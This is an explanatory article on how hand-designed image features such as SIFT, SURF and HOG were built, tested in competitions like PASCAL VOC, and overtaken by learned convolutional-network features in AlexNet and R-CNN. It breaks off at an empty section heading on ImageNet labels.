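# Hand-engineered features in computer vision: SIFT, HOG and their displacement by learned features

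## How SIFT, SURF and HOG were designed and tested

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that deals with naming and locating the things in a picture. A program receives a picture as a grid of brightness values, which are hard to recognise objects from because almost all of them change when the camera moves slightly or a lamp is turned on. Recognition programs therefore start by computing *features*, which are numbers that a later stage uses in place of the raw pixels. Until about 2012 people wrote the formulas for these features by hand, and two designs dominated. David Lowe, at the University of British Columbia, published SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform) in 1999 and a much revised version in 2004. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) in 2005. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*,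 Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) presented a neural network that found objects far more accurately, but they still credited SIFT and HOG with much of the previous decade's progress.

Both designs use gradients. The gradient at a pixel is the direction and strength of the change in brightness there, which a program computes by subtracting the brightness values of neighboring pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.3 higher just right of the pixel than just left of it, and 0.4 higher just below than just above. The strength is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the direction is about 53 degrees from the horizontal. Gradients are strong along outlines and close to zero on a blank wall. They also remove some effects of lighting. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves them unchanged, and doubling the contrast doubles their strength but does not change their direction.

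The features were then passed to a classifier, usually a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give an example with five weighted features and a threshold of 7.5. One image region scores 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it is labelled background; another scores 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 9 and is labelled as the object. One way to fit the weights is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses labelled examples to find the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. Some systems added steps between the features and the classifier, such as counts of "visual words" or templates with movable parts, but people still designed the features and training fitted only the later stages.

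A convolutional network instead applies many small filters at every position in the image, then passes the results through more layers of filters and finally to a classifier. Training sets the weights of both the filters and the classifier, so nobody designs the features by hand.

### SIFT

Lowe built SIFT to recognise one particular object, such as a specific toy train, in a cluttered photograph, given an earlier photograph of it. The program has to find the same spots in both photographs and describe each one with nearly the same numbers. Each spot, together with its scale and orientation, is a *keypoint*, and the list of numbers summarising the patch around it is its *descriptor*. *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (Lowe, 1999) described the first version, and *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) the mature one. The mature version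 finds about 2,000 keypoints in a typical 500 × 500 pixel picture.

The search begins with blurring. Write L(x, y, σ) for the brightness at the point (x, y) after a Gaussian blur of width σ, in which each pixel takes a weighted average of its surroundings. The program blurs the picture by a series of widths, each k times the one before, and subtracts neighbouring versions:

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

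Detail much finer than σ is gone from both versions, and anything much broader remains in both, so the subtraction leaves mainly blobs about the size of σ. A white disc on a black background produces a single peak in D, at the disc's centre and at the blur width that fits its radius. If the disc is twice as large in a second photograph, the peak moves to twice the blur width, which is how the program recovers scale. The program finds peaks by comparing each value of D with 26 neighbours (eight at the same blur width and nine at each of the next widths up and down) and keeps the point only if its value is the largest or smallest of them all. Lowe chose this function partly because subtraction takes little computation. It also closely approximates the scale-normalised Laplacian, whose peaks had proved the most stable of several candidates in earlier experiments by Krystian Mikolajczyk.

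Many of these peaks are useless for matching. Some are so faint that noise could have made them, and the program drops any point where D, after a small correction for the peak's exact position, is below 0.03 in size. Others lie on edges. Along a straight edge D forms a ridge, steep across the edge and almost level along it, so a little noise can slide the peak a long way. Lowe's program therefore discards a point if the curvature of D in one direction is more than ten times the curvature at right angles to it. There is a neat shortcut here. For two curvatures α and β with ratio r,

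(α + β)² / αβ = (r + 1)² / r

and the sum and product on the left are the trace and determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives. The program never has to solve for α and β; it only checks that the left-hand side is below 11²/10 = 12.1. In Lowe's worked example, a small picture of 233 × 189 pixels, 832 peaks shrink to 729 after the test for faintness and to 536 after the test for edges.

Next the program gives each keypoint an orientation. It sorts the gradients around the point into 36 bins of 10 degrees each, giving more weight to stronger and nearer gradients, and takes the fullest bin as the keypoint's orientation. If another peak in the histogram reaches 80% of the highest, the program creates a second keypoint at the same place with that orientation. This happens at about 15% of points, and Lowe found that it made matching noticeably more stable. The program then measures every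 position and angle relative to the keypoint's scale and orientation, so rotating or enlarging the picture has little effect on these measurements.

SIFT computes the descriptor from a 16 × 16 grid of gradient samples around the keypoint. It divides the grid into 16 regions of 4 × 4 samples and adds up gradient strength in eight directions within each region, giving 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. A gradient can shift by up to four samples and still fall in the same region, so the descriptor tolerates small changes in shape and viewpoint. SIFT also shares each gradient among neighbouring regions and directions, so that one crossing a border does not cause a sudden change in the descriptor. It then rescales the 128 numbers to a vector of length 1, which cancels any overall change of contrast. Uneven lighting can still make a few gradients much stronger while barely changing their direction, so SIFT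 clips every entry at 0.2 and rescales to length 1 again. This gives more weight to the directions of the gradients and less to the strength of the largest ones.

To match a new image, the program finds the nearest descriptor to each of the image's own descriptors in a database built from earlier images. Most keypoints in a cluttered scene have no correct match in the database, so their nearest neighbours must be rejected. A fixed limit on distance works badly because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others. Lowe instead divided the distance to the nearest descriptor by the distance to the nearest one from a different object, and rejected the match if the ratio exceeded 0.8. Suppose these distances are 0.45 and 0.90 for one keypoint. The ratio is 0.5, so the match is kept. If the distances for a second keypoint are 0.40 and 0.44, the ratio is 0.91 and the match is rejected.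 Its nearest descriptor is closer than the first keypoint's, but two different objects fit almost equally well. In Lowe's tests, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones.

The remaining matches still include errors, so the program looks for at least three that agree on the object's position, size and orientation, and then checks the geometry in more detail. The system has no trained classifier. Other researchers later combined SIFT descriptors with classifiers to recognise whole categories such as cars or dogs, a task Lowe had not tuned them for.

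### How Lowe chose the numbers

Lowe took the idea for the SIFT descriptor from complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle even if it moves somewhat across the retina. He drew on simulations by Shimon Edelman, Nathan Intrator and Tomaso Poggio, who compared rigid matching of gradients with a model of these cells. On computer-drawn objects turned by 20 degrees, recognition rose from 35% with rigid matching to 94% with the model. SIFT instead tolerates movement by pooling gradients within regions, and Lowe had no guidance from neuroscience on how many regions or directions to use.

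Those settings came from experiments. In 1999 Lowe artificially altered 20 pictures and adjusted the sampling and smoothing so that the same keypoints were found in the altered versions. When he applied rotation, shrinking, stretching, noise and lighting changes together, 78.6% of keypoints reappeared at the right place and scale. The 1999 descriptor had 160 numbers, from a 4 × 4 grid at one scale and a 2 × 2 grid at a coarser one.

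Lowe's 2004 tests were larger. He used 32 pictures, including outdoor scenes, faces, aerial photographs and industrial images, and again distorted them by computer, so he knew exactly where each keypoint should reappear. The pictures supplied a database of about 40,000 keypoints. To choose the descriptor's size, he varied the grid from 1 × 1 to 5 × 5 regions, with 4, 8 or 16 directions, and counted how often the nearest descriptor in the database was the right one. He deliberately made the task hard by using a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees and 4% noise. A single region did very badly. Accuracy rose up to the 4 × 4 grid with eight directions, which gives a descriptor of 128 numbers. Beyond that, extra regions or directions could reduce accuracy, because a finer description is also more sensitive to distortion. A 5 × 5 grid did better on some easier versions of the task. Among the grids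 tested, 128 is therefore the right length for matching under heavy distortion, and Lowe claimed only that it did consistently well on a range of matching tasks.

Lowe did not always choose the setting that performed best in his tests. Repeatability kept rising as he blurred the image more before searching for keypoints, but he stopped at σ = 1.6 to save computation. He used three blur widths per doubling of scale because that gave the highest share of keypoints found again. The total number of correct matches kept growing with more widths, and he said that many applications would do better with more than three.

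In 2006 Bay, Tuytelaars and Van Gool introduced SIFT's best-known successor, SURF (Speeded Up Robust Features), which was designed to be faster. SURF locates keypoints from the second derivatives of a Gaussian-blurred image, but it replaces the Gaussian filters with crude box filters that add and subtract the sums of rectangular blocks of pixels. A precomputed table of running totals, the integral image, gives the sum over any upright rectangle in four additions, however large the rectangle. The descriptor keeps SIFT's 4 × 4 layout but stores four numbers per region instead of eight, for a total of 64. On one test picture SURF took 354 milliseconds and SIFT took 1,036. In the designers' own trial, which involved identifying 22 museum objects in 116 photographs, SURF was right 82.6% of the time and SIFT 78.1%, a difference of about five photographs. SIFT's careful Gaussian mathematics evidently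 mattered less than its general layout.

### HOG

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) wanted to find any upright person in a photograph, whatever the person's clothes or build, so matching against stored pictures of one object would not work. Their detector slides a window of 64 × 128 pixels over the picture at many sizes, computes one long feature vector per window and uses a linear SVM to classify each window as "person" or "not a person". HOG describes the whole window on a regular grid, without searching for keypoints.

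The program first computes the gradient at every pixel by subtraction, without blurring the image. In a colour picture, it uses the colour channel with the strongest gradient at that pixel. It divides the window into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and, in each cell, adds up gradient strength in nine orientation bins, each 20 degrees wide. The bins cover 0 to 180 degrees, so a dark-to-light edge counts the same as a light-to-dark one. This helps detect people, who may wear a dark coat against a bright wall or the reverse.

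Gradient strength varies a great deal with local contrast, between sunlight and shadow for instance, so the program then groups the cells into blocks of 2 × 2 and rescales the numbers in each block together. The blocks are 16 pixels wide and overlap by half, so they start every 8 pixels. Across the window there is room for (64 − 16)/8 + 1 = 7 of them, and down it for (128 − 16)/8 + 1 = 15. Each block holds 4 cells with 9 bins apiece, or 36 numbers, and the full vector has

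7 × 15 × 4 × 9 = 3,780

numbers. A cell in the interior of the window belongs to four blocks and enters the vector four times, each time rescaled against different neighbours. The SVM learns one weight for each of the 3,780 entries. The detector accepts every window whose weighted sum clears the threshold, and a last step removes overlapping detections with lower scores.

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Dalal and Triggs reported that HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT collection. They therefore assembled a harder one, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and settings, which became known as the INRIA dataset. They measured the share of people the detector missed when its threshold was set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 windows. False alarms can still be common at that rate, because a picture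 of 640 × 480 pixels contains 3,285 window positions at a single size, with steps of 8 pixels, and the search covers many sizes.

With the data and the measure fixed, they altered one stage of the computation and trained again. These are controlled experiments in the ordinary sense, and several of the effects were large:

| Change to the detector | Effect at one false alarm per 10,000 windows |
|---|---|
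| Blur the picture before taking gradients | Recall falls from 89% to 80% |
| Leave out the local normalisation | Recall falls by 27 points |
| Leave out orientation | Recall falls by 33 points |

Recall is the share of people found, so 89% recall means 11% were missed. Other choices made little difference. The Georgia Tech slides list colour as slightly better than greyscale, and a square-root adjustment of brightness as very slightly better than none. The result for blurring is the most surprising, since SIFT computes its gradients from a blurred image. Dalal and Triggs concluded that gradients should be computed at a fine scale and pooled in fairly coarse cells. Blurring before computing the gradients removes sharp edges, while pooling afterwards loses only their exact positions.

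### Beyond the designs that the tests covered

Experiments like these can show that local normalisation matters for finding upright people, or that 16 regions work better than one for matching tilted surfaces. But they compare only variants within a range the designer has already chosen, so they can't reveal a better feature outside it. Other researchers soon found such features for both SIFT and HOG.

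About a year later, in 2005, Mikolajczyk and Schmid's *A Performance Evaluation of Local Descriptors* compared ten descriptors on pictures of the same scenes under different viewing conditions. SIFT-type descriptors performed best, largely regardless of which method had located the keypoints. This is better evidence for SIFT than Lowe's own tests, because Mikolajczyk and Schmid had not designed SIFT and they included rival designs. But the top performer was their own variant, GLOH. It replaces SIFT's square grid with a layout like a dartboard, with an undivided centre and two rings of eight sectors each. Each of these 17 regions has 16 directions, which gives 272 numbers. Principal component analysis, a statistical method of compression, then reduces them to 128. Lowe had tested different numbers of squares but no other shapes. GLOH's design also depended a little on data, since Mikolajczyk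 and Schmid computed the compression from 47,000 image patches.

The measure used to test HOG was also flawed, because it scored separate windows rather than whole pictures. In 2009 Dollár, Wojek and colleagues showed in *Pedestrian Detection* that scores on windows can fail to predict how well a detector does on whole pictures. Scoring by window ignores detections at the wrong size or position. A classifier could also pick up traces of cropping, because the test windows with people in them were cropped from larger pictures and the empty ones were not. Two detectors developed after HOG had done this. HOG still did well on whole INRIA pictures, finding about 80% of people with one false alarm allowed per picture.

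The INRIA images were a more serious limitation. The people in them are mostly large and fully visible, with a median height of 279 pixels, while the median was 48 pixels in the video that Dollár and colleagues filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Even among people in that video who were fully visible and at least 80 pixels tall, HOG's recall was 60%. Dalal and Triggs had tuned their detector for people at the distances typical of holiday snapshots, and they could not have learned from their tests how well it would work from a moving car.

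Omran, Hosang and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?*, reviewed more than 40 pedestrian detectors and concluded that better features had constantly driven progress. Much of the gain came from adding colour. Dalal and Triggs had used colour only to choose the strongest gradient at each pixel and then discarded it. Later detectors kept three colour channels beside seven gradient channels, and these ten channels were still enough for top results in 2014. To test the effect of features, Omran and colleagues trained a series of detectors on increasingly rich features, all using boosted decision trees, and found that gradients and colour explained much of the improvement since the early 2000s. They wrote that the field had found such features mostly by "extensive trial and error".

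Lowe recognized early that features could be learned instead of designed by hand. In his 1999 paper he noted that in a later stage of the primate visual system, the neurons whose responses most resemble SIFT features depend on what the animal has previously seen. In the conclusion of his 2004 paper he suggested future research on learning features for particular object categories, which he thought would matter most for generic classes whose members vary widely in appearance. He cited work in which Weber, Welling, Fergus, Perona and Zisserman had already learned small sets of local features for such classes. In the long term he expected systems to use "both prior and learned features", in proportions that would depend on how much training data each category had.

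## Visual words and part models in open competitions, 2003 to 2012

SIFT and HOG turn patches and windows into numbers. Deciding from those numbers whether a photograph contains a dog, or where to draw a box around the dog, takes a further step. In the years after 2003, most systems did this with either visual words, usually computed from SIFT descriptors, or deformable part models, computed from HOG. Researchers entered both in open competitions, which were a stricter test than the designers' own because entrants could not see the labels of the test photographs.

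### Visual words

A photograph yields hundreds or thousands of SIFT descriptors, and the number varies between photographs, but an SVM needs a list of fixed length. In 2003 Sivic and Zisserman's *Video Google* borrowed a way around this from text search. They wanted to find every shot in a film that showed an object the user had outlined. They took about 200,000 descriptors from part of the film *Run Lola Run* and grouped them by k-means clustering, which starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns each descriptor to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats the last two steps. The final centres, about 16,000 of them, are the visual words. The program then replaced every descriptor in the film with its nearest word and built an index of the frames in which each word occurred. To search, it looked up the words inside the outline and ranked frames by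 how many they shared, giving rare words more weight.

Replacing each descriptor with its nearest visual word discards detail, but in a test on 164 frames from 19 places in the film, matching words performed no worse than matching the descriptors directly. The ranking was perfect for 17 of the places. In one of the other two, two frames showed the same pavement from very different viewpoints, and only two of the more than 500 regions in each frame corresponded. This failure arose before descriptors were assigned to words, because the detector found too few of the same regions in both frames.

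In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004), Csurka, Dance and colleagues applied the same idea to identifying the kind of object in a photograph. They had 1,776 photographs in seven classes, including faces, cars, phones and bikes. Their program computes SIFT descriptors, assigns each to the nearest of 1,000 visual words, counts how often each word occurs, and passes the counts to a classifier.

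Suppose the vocabulary had only five words, and these happened to correspond to a curved rim, crossed spokes, an eye, leaves and the corner of a brick. (Real words come out of the clustering and often have no such name.) A photograph of a bicycle against a wall, with ten patches, might give the counts

(4, 3, 0, 1, 2)

If training has given the "bike" classifier the weights (1, 1, −1, −0.5, 0), the score is 4 + 3 − 0.5 = 6.5. A "face" classifier with weights (−0.5, −1, 2, 0, 0) gives −2 − 3 = −5. The program trains one classifier per class and picks the class with the highest score, here "bike".

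Csurka and colleagues misclassified 15% of the photographs with linear SVMs and 28% with Naïve Bayes, a simpler classifier that treats each visual word as independent evidence. Both classifiers used the same vocabulary, so the choice of classifier alone nearly halved the errors. The SVM still labelled 34% of the phones as faces, which the researchers attributed to the large number of faces in the training set.

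Counting visual words ignores where they occur in the picture. Shuffling the ten patches of the bicycle photograph would not change the counts. Csurka and colleagues expected to need geometry once they had more classes, and in 2006 Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce added some in *Beyond Bags of Features* with a *spatial pyramid*. Their program counts words over the whole picture, then in each cell of a 2 × 2 grid, then in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. With 200 words, that makes 200 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 4,200 counts. To compare two pictures, it takes the smaller of the two counts for each word in each cell and adds these up, weighting the whole picture by 1/4, the 2 × 2 grid by 1/4 and the 4 × 4 grid by 1/2. Suppose a word for smooth sky occurs six times in each picture. If all six are in the same small cell both times, the word contributes 6/4 + 6/4 + 6/2 = 6. If they are at the top of one picture and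 the bottom of the other, only the count for the whole picture matches, and the word contributes 6/4 = 1.5.

With SIFT features, the pyramid raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.1% on 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and coasts, and from 41.2% to 64.6% on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 object classes. Lazebnik and colleagues also tried the pyramid with much cruder features, which recorded only edge points in eight directions at two scales. On Caltech-101 these scored 15.5% without the pyramid, about 26 points below SIFT. With the pyramid they reached 54.0%, which was 11 points below SIFT with the pyramid and well above SIFT without it. Adding information about position therefore removed more than half of SIFT's advantage over the cruder features on Caltech-101.

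Results on Caltech-101 overstate the benefit of a fixed grid, because most of the objects are centred in the picture with little clutter around them. On the Graz photographs, where bikes and people vary widely in size and pose, the grid added only about three or four points.

### Deformable part models

The detector of Dalal and Triggs compares each window with a single rigid template of HOG weights. A cyclist who leans forward, or a person with one arm raised, no longer fits it. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, kept a template for the whole object, which they called the root filter, and added smaller templates for its parts. The part templates use HOG features at twice the resolution, so in a face model the root can capture the outline and the parts can capture the eyes and mouth. Each part has an ideal position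 relative to the root and may move away from it at a cost. For a given position of the root,

score = R₀ + Σᵢ max [ Rᵢ(dx, dy) − costᵢ(dx, dy) ] + bias

R₀ is the response of the root filter, a weighted sum of the HOG features beneath it. Rᵢ(dx, dy) is the response of part i when it sits dx cells across and dy cells down from its ideal position, and the maximum runs over all displacements. The penalty is a quadratic function of dx and dy, so it grows increasingly fast as the part moves farther away, like the energy in a stretched spring.

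In an example model with a root and two parts, each part has a penalty of 0.1 × (dx² + dy²) for moving dx and dy cells from its ideal position, and the bias is −1.2. The root responds with 1.0. The head template responds with 0.3 at its ideal position and 1.1 two cells higher, where the head really is. The penalty for moving there is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which leaves 0.7, so the head moves. The foot template responds with 0.5 at its ideal position and 0.55 one cell to the left. Moving would leave only 0.45 after the penalty of 0.1, so the foot stays. The total score is 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.0. With rigid parts it would have been 0.6, and a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the window.

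Since the parts are connected only to the root, the program can find the best place for each part separately. A fast algorithm does this for all root positions at once, in time proportional to the number of positions. For objects that look different from different sides, Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained several such models, for instance one for side views of bicycles and one for front views, and used whichever scored highest.

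Training is harder than for a rigid template, because the training photographs come with a box around each object and no information about its parts. The part positions are *latent*, or hidden, and Felzenszwalb and colleagues called their method a latent SVM. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed, and place the parts in each example of the object wherever they score highest.
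2. Keep those placements fixed, and refit all the weights (root, parts and springs) so that the objects score high and the background scores low.

The second step is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It stays convex even though the parts can still move over the background, where every placement has to score low. Neither step can make the fit worse, so the procedure converges, but it may reach a poor solution if it starts from a poor one. The researchers therefore first trained the root as an ordinary HOG template, then placed six parts over the regions where its weights were largest. One photograph can supply 100,000 background windows, so the program keeps only those that the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong, and updates this set as the model changes.

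They also found that they could compress HOG's 36 numbers per cell to 11 and detect objects just as well. Their final version used 31 numbers, including some for edge directions that distinguish light-to-dark from dark-to-light, and this improved results for most classes.

### The PASCAL VOC protocol

The main competition for both systems was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, which a group of European researchers ran every year until 2012. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes its rules and its last five years. The photographs came from Flickr, and from 2007 the challenge covered 20 classes, including aeroplanes, bottles, cats, chairs and people. The organisers released labelled training photographs and, later, unlabelled test photographs. Entrants had about three months to run their programs and send the results to a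 server. They could submit only one entry per method, which made it hard to tune a program to the test set.

In the classification contest, a program rated its confidence that each photograph contained, say, a dog. In the detection contest, it also had to draw a box around each dog. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than 50% of the total area the two covered. Suppose both boxes measure 100 × 100 pixels and one lies 30 pixels to the side of the other. They share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, which gives 54%, a correct detection. At 35 pixels, the overlap falls to 48% and the box is a false alarm. Extra boxes on a dog the program had already found also counted as false alarms.

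Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false alarms in one score. The organisers sorted a program's detections from most to least confident and, at each correct one, calculated precision, the share of detections so far that were right. They then averaged these values over all the objects in the test set, counting missed objects as zero. For example, if a test set has four dogs and a program's detections are right, right, wrong and right, it has missed one dog. Precision at the three correct detections is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%. Before 2010 the organisers used a coarser version that sampled precision at fixed points.

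### Seven years of results

Dalal and Triggs's detector won the detection contest in 2006. Everingham and colleagues report that visual words with an SVM was the dominant method among classification entries in 2007.

Deformable part models then became the standard in detection. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, reported that their entries had the highest AP in 6 of the 20 classes in 2007, 7 in 2008 and 7 in 2009, and the team was joint winner in 2008 and 2009. After the 2008 contest, the team compared an improved version with that year's entries on the same data, and it had the highest AP in 9 of the 20 classes. The team released its code, and many later entrants built on it. In 2010 three systems beat the team's own system on mean AP, and all three extended it with more features, more parts or more use of context. The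 winner, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, added local binary patterns, a designed feature that records which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it.

The team's own experiments showed why the part models won. On the 2007 photographs of people, a single rigid HOG template scored an AP of 12%. Three templates for different views scored 30%, adding parts raised this to 36%, and letting the model choose whether the person faced left or right raised it to 42%. Every version used HOG features, so changes to the later stages alone more than tripled the score. The published system had a mean AP of 29.1% on the 2007 test set, and Felzenszwalb, Girshick and McAllester (2010), in *Discriminatively Trained Deformable Part Models*, later reported 34.1% for their fourth release, which still used HOG. The labels for that test set were public by then, so these later gains did not undergo the same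 check as a competition entry.

Winners of the classification contest kept visual words and changed other parts of the system. The 2009 winner represented each descriptor with several words, where earlier systems had used only the nearest one. The 2010 winner added the outputs of a part-model detector. The 2012 winner, from Singapore, used visual words, a spatial pyramid and an SVM, with separate models for subtypes such as different kinds of chair. It beat every other entry in all 20 classes.

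The 2012 detection winner, from the University of Amsterdam, replaced the sliding window with candidate boxes, which it made by dividing the picture into segments of similar appearance and merging them. Because it had far fewer boxes to examine, it could describe each one with visual words and a spatial pyramid and use a slower, more powerful SVM. It had the best AP in 11 classes. An Oxford system, which took the 100 best boxes from a part model and rescored them with extra features and context, was best in six.

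The best scores from any entry in 2010, which the part-model team listed, and in 2012, which the organisers listed, show where detection was improving:

| Class | Best AP in 2010 | Best AP in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 58.4% | 65.0% |
| Cat | 47.7% | 53.6% |
| Potted plant | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Bicycle | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Person | 47.5% | 46.1% |
| Chair | 20.0% | 19.5% |

Averaged over all 20 classes, the best score rose from 39.5% to 42.8%. The comparison is rough, because the organisers added photographs to the test set between the two contests. They made a fairer comparison by scoring every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test photographs, which all the later test sets included. For most classes the best detection AP rose gradually over the four years, though less than in classification, where every class ended higher than it began.

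Progress in detection with designed features had therefore slowed by 2012 but not stopped. Even the slow rise in scores overstates the progress in methods, because the number of training photographs grew from 7,054 in 2009 to 11,540 in 2012. A constant test set makes the scores easier to compare, but it does not correct for the extra training data.

Everingham and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the scores of all the 2012 classification entries, fitting it on half of the test photographs and testing it on the other half. The combination beat the best single entry in 17 of 20 classes, by 13 points for potted plants. The entries evidently made different mistakes, so the designed features could support a higher score than the winner's.

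### ImageNet 2012

The 2012 ImageNet classification challenge had 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million labelled training photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as VOC had. A program could give five labels for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. It has roughly 60 million weights, arranged in five layers of filters followed by three layers in which every unit is connected to every unit of the layer before. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors. To keep the network from memorising the photographs, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies and used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

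AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had combined several classifiers that used SIFT and other designed descriptors. The team summarised the descriptors as Fisher vectors, which refine visual words by also recording how the descriptors near each word differ from it. Its system benefited from a decade of improvements to the stages after feature extraction, and it trained on the same 1.2 million photographs as AlexNet. Everingham and colleagues, who ran a contest that visual-word methods had won year after year, wrote that AlexNet had significantly outperformed such methods.

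The winner's extra training data does not explain the gap. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection, but the other five together had an error of 16.4%. The two entries also differed in almost everything else. AlexNet had learned features, many more layers, far more trained weights and a classifier trained together with the features. Because the ranking compared whole systems, it could not show how much each of these differences contributed to the ten-point gap. It also could not show whether such a network would be useful for a problem like VOC detection, which had about 11,500 training photographs and required systems to draw boxes around objects.

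## Experiments that put learned features in place of designed ones

At the workshop for the 2012 ImageNet challenge, researchers debated how far AlexNet's result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC. In November 2013, Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley answered with a detector called R-CNN, short for regions with convolutional neural network (CNN) features. Like earlier detectors, it used linear SVMs to classify candidate boxes, but the SVMs took learned features from the CNN as input.

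### R-CNN

R-CNN finds objects in four steps:

1. Selective search, the method behind the Amsterdam team's detector, proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. The program stretches or squeezes the contents of each box to 227 × 227 pixels.
3. A network with AlexNet's layout turns those pixels into 4,096 features.
4. One linear SVM per class scores the features, and the program drops any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

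VOC had too few labelled photographs to train a network of this size from scratch, so the team first trained it to classify ImageNet's photographs, a stage called *pre-training*. They then replaced the output layer with one for the 20 VOC classes plus background and continued training on boxes from VOC, a stage called *fine-tuning*. They used a tenth of the original learning rate in this second stage to avoid erasing what the network had already learned.

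| Detector | Mean AP on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| Part model, HOG | 33.7% |
| Part model, HOG plus learned contour features | 29.1% |
| Part model, learned sparse codes | 34.3% |
| R-CNN, pre-training only | 46.2% |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned | 54.2% |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned, with box correction | 58.5% |

The systems in the second and third rows also use learned features, but they score about the same as HOG. One learned to recognise 150 kinds of short contour, and the other learned 100 small brightness patterns and described each patch as a mixture of them. Each system was built on its own weaker part model, in which the learned features beat HOG by 2.5 and 4 points respectively. Learning features from data was evidently not enough by itself to produce R-CNN's 20-point lead.

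Fine-tuning R-CNN added 8.0 points, mostly through the network's last two layers. It added only 3.1 points when the features came from the last convolutional layer, which precedes those two. Girshick and colleagues inferred that the convolutional features were general and that fine-tuning mainly fitted a better classifier on them. Part of R-CNN's advantage therefore comes from a classifier inside the network, although the convolutional features scored 44.2% even without fine-tuning.

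On VOC 2012, R-CNN reached 53.3%, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best. Even taking the highest contest score for each class that year gives an average of only 42.8%. The team submitted results only once for each of two versions of R-CNN.

The closest comparison with SIFT comes from VOC 2010, because the Amsterdam system used the same box proposals as R-CNN. The Amsterdam system scored 35.1% with SIFT visual words, while R-CNN scored 50.2% without box correction and 53.7% with it. The type of SVM and the number of features don't explain the gap, since the Amsterdam system had the more powerful SVM and used about 360,000 numbers per box. Some of the gap might come from training, where R-CNN's SVMs treated a box as background if its overlap with a real object was below 0.3, while the Amsterdam team set this limit at 0.5. When Girshick and colleagues tried 0.5 in R-CNN,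 its score fell by 5 points.

### A part model with either kind of feature

Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept more of the old detector. They showed that each step a deformable part model takes to score a picture is equivalent to a network layer:

| Step in the part model | Network layer |
|---|---|
| Compare the root and part templates with the features at every position | Convolution, with one filter per template |
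| Let each part move to its best position, at a cost | Distance-transform pooling |
| Add the root's score to the scores of the parts at their proper offsets | Convolution with a filter that holds a single 1 per template and zeros elsewhere |
| Keep the best of several models, such as side and front views | Maxout, which passes on the largest of its inputs |

The second layer was new. Ordinary networks use max pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one within a fixed distance. Distance-transform pooling computes

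D(p) = max over q of [ f(q) − d(p − q) ]

where f(q) is the template's response at position q and d is the cost of moving there. If d is zero up to k cells away and infinite beyond, this is max pooling. In a part model d is quadratic, and training sets its coefficients. The head template in the earlier example responded with 1.1 two cells from its ideal position, which the penalty reduced to 0.7. Max pooling with k = 2 would count the full 1.1, and with k = 1 it would miss that response altogether.

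A part model is thus a small convolutional network that runs on HOG features. The researchers replaced HOG with the five convolutional layers of R-CNN's network, pre-trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned. They kept those layers fixed and trained the part model on top with the usual latent SVM. The mean AP on VOC 2007 was:

| Features | No parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2% | 33.7% |
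| Learned | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Learned features outscore HOG by 18 points without parts and by 11 with them. Parts help HOG a great deal because a HOG cell covers only a few pixels. Each learned feature draws on a patch of 163 × 163 pixels, and some already respond to a cat's head or a person's face. When the researchers dropped the parts and applied max pooling to the learned features, the score rose to 45.2%. How much a detector gains from the swap therefore depends on the rest of its design, which researchers had spent years adapting to HOG.

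The gain from replacing HOG with learned features depends on the class. With eight parts, average precision rose from 10.2% to 32.2% for birds and from 12.7% to 39.2% for dogs. For cars, which are rigid and have strong outlines, HOG stayed slightly ahead, at 58.2% against 55.7%.

The two versions differed in more than their features. The learned version used three models per class instead of six, and it was trained on different background examples. HOG part models normally take these only from pictures that do not contain the object. The learned version also used boxes that overlapped an object poorly, as R-CNN does. Without those boxes, its best score fell from 45.2% to 38.8%. That is still 5 points above the full HOG model, but the researchers gave no score for HOG trained with the new examples, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the features alone.

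### How much came from ImageNet's labels

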